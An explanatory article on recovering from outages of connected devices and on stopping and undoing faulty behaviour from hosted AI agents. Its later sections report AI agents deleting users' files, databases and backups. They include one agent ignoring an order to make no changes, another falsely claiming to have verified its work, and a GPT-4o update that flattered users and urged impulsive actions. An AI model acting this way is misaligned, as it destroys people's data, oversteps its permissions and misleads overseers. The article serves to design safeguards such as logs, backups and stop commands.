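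The company changed its servers to discard outdated print jobs and planned to add the same check to the printers. It also planned for its X1 printers to check for an object on the plate with their built-in laser sensor. Its P1 printers lack the sensor, so they would ask the owner to confirm that the plate was empty. These checks would be on by default, but owners could turn them off.

Rejecting old jobs would prevent most surprise prints, but a job could still run twice within the time limit. The printer could prevent this by storing the number of each job it starts and ignoring repeats, much as a payment service can recognize a repeated charge. The check on the plate is useful even if both measures fail.

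Before a service sends the messages that piled up during an outage, it should sort them by type. A late temperature reading may still be useful. If an owner changed a setting five times, only the last change matters. The service should discard any expired command to a motor or a heater and tell the owner.

### Copies that lost their repair path

A vendor can usually correct a device's software over the internet, but only if the device can still connect. An expired certificate is a common reason it can't. A certificate is a digital document that lets one machine check another's identity. After its expiry date the check fails, even if nobody has changed the software.

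The Wink hub connected a home's lights, thermostats and other devices to a phone app. On 18 April 2015, Wink's hubs lost their connection from 12:40 p.m. to 11 p.m. US Eastern time. Owners could not control their devices through the app, and schedules did not run. Wink (2015) attributed the outage to a misconfigured security measure from the product's early days. Engadget's *Wink smart home hubs knocked out by security certificate (update)* (2015) identified the cause as an expired certificate.

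Wink repaired most of the hubs with a software update. The rest were no longer online and could not receive it, so Wink asked their owners to send them back and wait for replacements.

The next day, Wink offered a second way to repair the hub. Engadget's *Wink has a fix ready for its busted smart home hubs* (2015) explains that the owner temporarily changed the DNS setting on the home router, which directed the hub to a special server. The hub could then download the correction. Wink warned that this took some technical skill, and it was inconvenient for anyone whose hub was in another building. More than five weeks after the outage, Wink's status page still had a notice for owners whose hubs needed repair.

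Hubs in shops had the same fault, according to *Wink smart hubs knocked offline, require fix after borked security update*, and Wink suspended sales. These hubs had not been online during the outage, so a vendor that counted only connected copies would have missed them.

Google's second-generation Chromecast and Chromecast Audio, which play video and music from a phone on a television or speaker, failed in a similar way in March 2025. The cause was a ten-year certificate that expired on 9 March, according to *Chromecast chaos* (Cluley, 2025). Users saw a message saying that their device was untrusted and might have outdated software.

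Many owners did a factory reset, which made the problem worse because reset devices had to be set up again, and the expired certificate also prevented setup. Google (2025) warned against resetting on its support forum on 10 March, but several owners replied that they had already done it because Google's troubleshooting instructions recommended it.

Google's updates show how much longer the reset devices took to repair:

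| Date | Devices still connected | Devices after a factory reset |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Google had found the cause | Google had found the cause |
| 13 March | A software correction began to go out | No correction yet |
| 14 March | The correction was due to reach all of them | No correction yet |
| 17 March | Google declared the fault fixed | An update to the phone app began to go out |
| 20 March | | The app update was due to reach everyone |

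One owner on the forum described a workaround of setting the phone's date back to 8 March before setting up the device. The certificate was still valid on that date, so the phone would accept it. At least one other owner reported that a workaround from the forum had failed.

Wink needed a second repair path through the router, and Google needed one through the phone app. A vendor should build and test such a path before selling the product. It can also set a test device's clock to the day after each certificate expires, then check that the device can still connect, install an update and complete setup after a factory reset. The same test should include an unopened device from the oldest stock, because one that has been in a box for three years has received none of the vendor's fixes.

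A device could also accept an expired certificate solely to download a correction. This is safe only if the vendor signs the correction with a separate key, so the device can detect a file from anyone else. An attacker might still offer an old version with a known weakness, so the device should refuse any version older than its own.

### When the separate repairs outweigh the outage

A status page usually gives the length of an outage but not the time that owners spend waiting for repairs afterwards. A simple calculation compares the two. Suppose that all *N* copies fail for *D* hours, and that when the service returns, a share *s* of them stay broken for another *R* hours on average. The outage costs *N* × *D* copy-hours, and the separate repairs cost *N* × *s* × *R*. The number of copies cancels out, so the repairs outweigh the outage when

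*s* × *R* > *D*

The table applies this to a three-hour outage of two million copies, which costs six million copy-hours before any separate repairs.

| Stuck copies | Extra repair time | *s* × *R* | Cost of the separate repairs | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72 hours | 0.72 hours | 1.44 million copy-hours | The outage, by about four times |
| 5% | 168 hours | 8.4 hours | 16.8 million copy-hours | The repairs, by nearly three times |

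In the second case, 95% of owners lose only three hours, yet the other 5% account for almost three-quarters of the total loss.

*R* has to be the average wait, which can be much longer than the typical one. If nine in ten stuck copies return after a day and the tenth takes 60 days, the average is about 166 hours, or almost a week. Owners who are away, or who don't know that a correction exists, can therefore add more to the loss than all the other owners combined.

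The repair time also tends to grow with the number of stuck copies. Suppose the vendor can repair 1,100 a day. If 1% of two million copies are stuck, the repairs take 18 days and the average wait for a repair is nine. If 5% are stuck, the repairs take 91 days and the average wait is about 45. Five times as many stuck copies cause 25 times the loss because each copy also waits about five times as long on average. At this repair rate, waiting for repairs causes more total loss than a three-hour outage once about 1.2% of copies are stuck.

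The Wink outage lasted 10 hours and 20 minutes. Wink did not publish the share of hubs that stayed offline afterward, but if a replacement took a week, waiting for replacements caused more total downtime than the outage once more than about 6% of hubs were stuck. The main Chromecast outage lasted much longer, about five days, and devices that had been reset stayed out of action for up to six days more. That extra wait could have caused more total downtime than the main outage only if at least five in six owners had reset their devices, which is unlikely.

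A quick repair matters little, even if many people have to do it. Pairing a phone with Codex again, as some users reportedly had to after the September outage, probably takes a few minutes. But the computers that CrowdStrike's update left unable to start needed repairs on site, so *R* could be days.

The calculation's main weakness is that it treats every lost hour as equal, though an hour without heating in January is worse than an hour without a music speaker. It also leaves out harm that doesn't depend on time, such as a damaged printer or a stranger seeing a private image. A vendor should count such harm separately.

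### A recovery checklist

Before an outage, the vendor should:

1. Multiply the number of copies by the requests each makes when it reconnects, then divide by the time over which they spread their attempts. The result should be no more than two-thirds of the service's capacity.
2. Give the copies growing random waits, and make sure they obey a refusal that tells them to wait longer.
3. Simulate all the copies reconnecting at once, and confirm that none receives another customer's data.
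4. Give every command that moves, heats or unlocks something an expiry time and a number, and have the device reject late and repeated ones.
5. Test each repair path with expired certificates, a device that has just had a factory reset, and a device from old stock.

When the service is ready to return, the vendor should:

6. Tell owners whether to restart their devices, and warn them not to do a factory reset if the device needs the service for setup. The message should reach them through a channel that doesn't depend on the failed service.
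7. Discard expired commands before reopening any connections.
8. Readmit 1% of the copies, check that they work and receive the right data, then readmit the rest in groups. Sign-in and safety functions should come first, and stored statistics last.
9. Admit fewer copies if the queue keeps growing, and go below the normal load if necessary.
10. List the copies that were online in the day before the outage but have not returned. Normal variation in the total number online could hide them.
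11. Contact the owners of the missing copies with a repair they can do themselves, and offer a visit or a replacement to those who can't.
12. Keep the incident open until the remaining copies have a working repair path, and publish the number of copies that needed separate repairs along with the length of the outage.

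## Stopping and undoing faulty behaviour from a hosted model

A hosted model can answer every request and still do damage, for example by deleting files nobody asked it to touch. The provider can stop such behaviour everywhere because agents on thousands of machines all call the same servers.

The provider can restore an earlier version of the model or change its system prompt, the standing instructions sent with each request. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's safety tests, says the rules on when the model must ask for confirmation are in the system prompt partly so that the company can update them quickly. Users don't have to install anything, because each machine's next request goes to the corrected model.

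Correcting a hosted model changes only what it does next. A deleted folder can be restored only if someone has a copy. A changed firewall setting stays changed until someone notices and works out the previous setting. Nobody can take back a message that 50 customers have read. Harmful behaviour by a hosted model is therefore a mixed failure, because the vendor can correct the model but can't undo all of its effects.

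A fault can also persist in an open session. The program sends the earlier conversation with each new request, so a corrected model may read a bad plan from an hour ago and follow it. Starting a new session after a correction avoids this.

### How long central corrections have taken

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. The company changed the system prompt late that night, which reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid new problems.

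OpenAI did not publish the share of users affected. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the update had finished rolling out. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well. Such trials measure approving clicks, among other things, and people may approve of flattery, a weakness that a staged release would have shared.

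Anthropic took longer to correct three overlapping faults in August and September 2025. The largest sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong type of server, which made the answers worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The routing was "sticky", so a user's later requests tended to go to the same servers as the first, and some people were affected much more than the overall percentages suggest.

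According to InfoQ (2025), one of the other two faults corrupted the output of Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August and of Sonnet 4 until 2 September, and the other affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The faults had different symptoms and affected different models, which made users' complaints hard to trace to any single cause. Anthropic was still adding Opus 3 to its list of affected models on 12 September, according to its *Model output quality* (2025).

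Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more faults, from March and April 2026. First, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default level of reasoning to shorten waits. Next, once a session had been idle for an hour, a bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Lastly, a new instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words, which contributed to a 3% drop on one of Anthropic's tests.

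| Fault | Began | Corrected | Duration | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | 24 April 2025 | Reduced on 27 April, removed about 29 April | 3 to 5 days | Not stated |
| Sonnet 4 requests reach the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 days | Up to 16% of requests; about 30% of Claude Code users at least once |
| Claude Code reasons less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days | Not stated, but most users kept the default |
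| Claude Code discards earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days | Not stated; only sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Claude Code limits the model's text | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days | Not stated |

Most of the delay came from recognizing and diagnosing the faults. OpenAI took about three days from the start of the release to recognize the problem, then changed its system prompt within hours. Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026 but at first couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. It then took more than a week to find the cause of the reasoning bug. Many of its staff were using different versions of the program from the public, and two unrelated internal changes hid the bug from them.

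The 2026 faults were in Claude Code and two related Anthropic products. The hosted model had not changed, and other companies' programs that called it directly were unaffected. Anthropic fixed the reasoning bug in version 2.1.101 and removed the word limit in version 2.1.116, so each copy of Claude Code had to be updated to get the fixes. A provider can correct every copy of a local agent with one change only if the fault is in the part the provider hosts.

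### Destructive cases so far

All of these were faults in the quality or manner of the models' responses. A worse model may leave bugs in a project, but none of the companies' reports describes mass deletion. There appears to be no documented case of one fault in a hosted model destroying data on many machines.

GPT-5.6 came closest, in July 2026. The investor Matt Shumer reported that it had deleted almost all the files on his Mac, and the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported that it had deleted his production database. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, wrote that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" (quoted in Willison, 2026). OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes the incidents as affecting users globally, but its summary is labelled as AI-generated. Some people would not have reported their incidents,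 so there may have been more than a handful, but the reports are far from evidence of thousands.

Sottiaux traced the most common form to `$HOME`, a variable that holds the location of the user's home folder. The model tried to point `$HOME` at a temporary folder, then mistakenly deleted the real home folder. This could happen if, for example, the change applied to one command but not to the later cleanup command. It mostly affected people who had given Codex full access to the machine without turning on its sandbox, which confines the agent to certain folders, or its automatic review of risky actions.

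OpenAI had some warning. Its system card gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 0.83 for avoiding overwriting users' data, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be careful, but for GPT-5.6 it relied on training instead. In a simulation of the company's coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, though the rate stayed low. During internal use, someone authorized it to delete three virtual machines, and when it couldn't find them, it ran destructive cleanup on three others.

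OpenAI made changes both in its cloud and on users' devices. It told Codex not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`, strengthened the automatic checks on deletions, and added safety training for the model, according to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported the correction on 20 August, more than five weeks after the first complaints. The correction could not restore files that Codex had already deleted.

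OpenAI later found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions. Individual complaints about OpenAI's agents have continued, including lasertiger's *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd*, which is about another model, GPT-6 Sol.

A fault in Codex itself may have harmed more machines, though much less severely. In June 2026, Notebookcheck reported that Codex's default settings logged so much detail that it wrote about 37 terabytes to one user's drive in 21 days. Solid-state drives wear out as they are written to, and a typical one-terabyte drive is rated for about 600 terabytes of writes, so 37 terabytes would use up roughly 6% of its rated life. An update can stop the excessive writing but can't reverse the wear. Changing the hosted model would not have helped, because the fault was in the program on the user's machine.

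### What remains after two hours

Suppose a provider's model develops a fault, and 10,000 local agents each make 20 changes an hour with it, such as editing a file or sending a message. One change in 1,000 is harmful, and the provider corrects the model after two hours:

10,000 × 20 × 2 × 0.001 = 400 harmful changes

The correction stops new harmful changes, which had been occurring at 200 an hour, but the 400 already made remain. If these are spread at random, about 392 agents have made at least one, since an agent that makes 40 changes has a 1 − 0.999^40, or 3.9%, chance of making a harmful one. The other 9,600 or so owners have nothing to repair, but they have to check to find that out.

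If the agents worked around the clock, a fault that took three days to notice, as GPT-4o's did, would leave 14,400 harmful changes. Repairing them at an hour each would take 14,400 hours, compared with 400 for the two-hour fault.

The calculation also assumes that every agent stops doing harm when the model is corrected. Suppose 1% of the agents have each started a background script that wrongly deletes one file an hour. The scripts don't need the model, so if nobody stops them for 12 hours, those 100 machines lose another 1,200 files, which is three times the harm the model did directly.

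### Four ways to run an agent

A provider's ability to stop a fault depends on where the agent and the model run. When the provider hosts both, as with Claude Code on the web, it can end the agent's running jobs. If the user has downloaded the model, the provider can only offer a corrected version.

| Arrangement | Who can stop the fault | How fast | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and model both hosted | The provider, for everyone | Within minutes for running jobs; up to a day or so to replace a model | Messages sent, code uploaded, and changes to outside services |
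| Local agent, hosted model | The provider stops new decisions; the user stops the program and its jobs | The same for the model; background jobs run until someone ends them | All of those, plus altered files, settings and running jobs on each machine |
| Downloaded model with updates | The owner on one machine; the vendor through an update | At once where the owner acts; otherwise when each copy updates | The same local harm, and the fault itself on copies that have not updated |
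| Downloaded model without updates | Only the owner | When the owner learns of the fault and acts | The same local harm, and the fault until the owner replaces the model |

The times assume someone has already recognized the fault. A fully hosted agent leaves less to repair because it normally works on a copy of the user's code, so the user can discard a bad result. But if the agent can also send email or change a customer database, hosting it doesn't make those actions easier to undo.

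### Central hosting against downloaded models

The best argument for central hosting is that one correction protects everyone, including people who never hear about the fault. After the GPT-4o episode, the commentator Paul Roetzer pointed out that nobody could have rolled back an open-source model in the same way, Marketing AI Institute reports. Many users would have kept using the faulty version for months, and its developer might not have known who had it.

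Defenders of local models can reply that OpenAI's central control also spread the fault. The update reached ChatGPT's users in about two days without their asking for it. Someone with a downloaded model can refuse an update, or restore the old file without waiting for the vendor. Roetzer's point is therefore true of the developer but not of each owner.

The strongest argument for local models is that no single change or outage can reach all of them. A company can test one version for months and know that the same version will be running tomorrow. Advocates of hosting reply that copies of a model share its original flaws, even if they don't share its updates. If the downloaded file contains a dangerous behaviour, that behaviour is replicated in every copy, and every owner has to remove it separately. A host can also offer customers a fixed version of a model, which gives them some of the same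 stability, though the host can still withdraw it.

The two-hour example shows when each side is right. Suppose downloaded copies check for updates once a day at evenly spread times, all the agents run around the clock, and the vendor again takes two hours to respond. The fault can arrive in a new version, or be present in every copy from the start and become harmful when something else changes, such as a common tool.

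| Arrangement | Fault arrives in a new version | Fault was in every copy from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 400 harmful changes | 400 |
| Downloaded model with daily updates | 400 | 2,800 |
| Downloaded model without updates | None | 4,800 a day until owners act |

The totals for a new version are equal because the slow spread of the fault offsets the slow spread of the correction. In two hours, only about 833 of the downloaded copies fetch the bad version, but each keeps it for 24 hours, until its next check. For a flaw that was there from the start, only the correction is delayed. Each copy waits another 12 hours for it on average, which adds 2,400 harmful changes.

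Slow spread can also delay detection. If the vendor notices a fault only after 400 harmful changes, detection takes about 9.8 hours with the downloaded copies instead of two, and the harmful changes eventually total about 1,960. Downloaded models compare better if their owners test each version before installing it.

Central hosting is probably safer for most individual users, since few people follow reports of model faults or test new versions. An organisation that does test new versions, and has staff who can replace a model quickly, may do better with a fixed version for routine unattended work. The GPT-4o and Claude Code faults all came from deliberate changes, and a fixed version of everything, including the agent program, would have avoided them. Whichever option it chooses, the organisation needs a way to undo the agent's work on its own machines.

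### Action logs

In the two-hour example, the 400 harmful changes are among 400,000. At 10 seconds each, checking all of them takes about 1,100 hours. If the logs show that only 2% were deletions, messages or changes to settings, and the fault affected only those, checking them takes about 22 hours.

A useful log records the time and exact content of each action, and the versions of the program and model behind it. The model version matters because it can change during a session. In August 2026, Claude deleted a developer's 700 GB home directory during a test of deletion safeguards. Anthropic's safety system had switched the session to the older Opus 4.8, and the switch may have contributed to the deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

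Analyzing logs can also uncover a fault that the provider has missed. Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's April report did not confirm all her findings, but the symptoms she described closely matched those in the report.

The agent's own account is not enough to establish what it did. OpenAI's system card describes GPT-5.6 Sol writing that it had computed and verified an equation when it knew that it had not. A log of the agent's commands may not show the cause of a loss either. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one person reports that a friend's Documents folder emptied on the day Codex was installed, although the session log contained no command to delete or move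 it. Either the log was incomplete or something else emptied the folder. An operating system record could show which program did it. The log should be stored where the agent can't write, because an agent that deletes everything in the home folder also deletes any log kept there.

### Backups the agent can't delete

On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, along with its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and a single API call to the company's cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Backups protect against an agent only if the agent's account cannot delete them.

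In July 2025, an agent from the coding service Replit deleted a customer's database of more than 1,200 executives. The agent had ignored an order to make no changes, but a rollback restored the data, according to Adversa AI's list of such incidents.

The owner also has to keep backups for longer than a fault may go unnoticed. Claude Code's reasoning bug lasted 15 days. If an agent damages a rarely used file on the first day of such a fault and the owner keeps only a week of backups, every copy left when the fault ends contains the damage. Keeping daily copies for a week and weekly copies for three months would cover all the faults in the table of corrections and require storing about 20 copies.

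### Limits on irreversible actions

An agent can delete thousands of files before a person can stop it. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an incident in which Claude Code allegedly deleted about 466 files a second. At that rate, an owner who stopped it after ten seconds would already have lost more than 4,600 files. Limits on deletion therefore have to be in place before the agent starts.

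One approach is to delay the final step by moving deleted files to a holding folder and keeping outgoing messages in a queue. If the agents in the example held every such action for 30 minutes, about the last 100 of the 400 harmful changes would still be waiting when the correction arrived, and owners could cancel them. A 24-hour hold would let them cancel all 400, but it would make the agents useless for urgent messages, so the delay should depend on the action.

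*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that keeps all of an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. It also takes snapshots that the agent can use to reverse its own mistakes, and asks for permission as the agent needs access to more files. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents corrected themselves in eight, and the user could still review and reject the changes in all 11. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed fewer interactions with the user and matched the baseline success rate. Eleven tasks are too few to estimate how often it would fail. A file system also can't hold back an email or a command to a remote database, so those actions need their own queue or an account with fewer permissions.

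### A stop that ends everything

Closing the agent's window may leave its work running. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the deletion on Shumer's Mac reportedly came from a review sub-agent, a second agent that the first had started. A local stop command has to cover everything the agent has set in motion:

1. Block new actions by the agent and its sub-agents.
2. End their running commands and background scripts.
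3. Disable any scheduled jobs they created, so that the fault doesn't return overnight.
4. Cancel queued messages and deletions.
5. Withdraw the agent's passwords and access tokens, which also stops jobs on rented servers from using them.
6. List anything that it could not stop.

To do this, the program must record each job when the agent starts it. The command must also work without the hosted model, since a misbehaving agent can't be relied on to stop itself.

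Stopping at the wrong moment can cause harm too. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* found that the model sometimes deleted a file and recreated it when it couldn't apply an edit. An interruption between the two steps leaves the user without the file. The program can prevent this by writing the new version under a temporary name and then replacing the old file in a single operation, so that a stop before the replacement leaves the old file in place.
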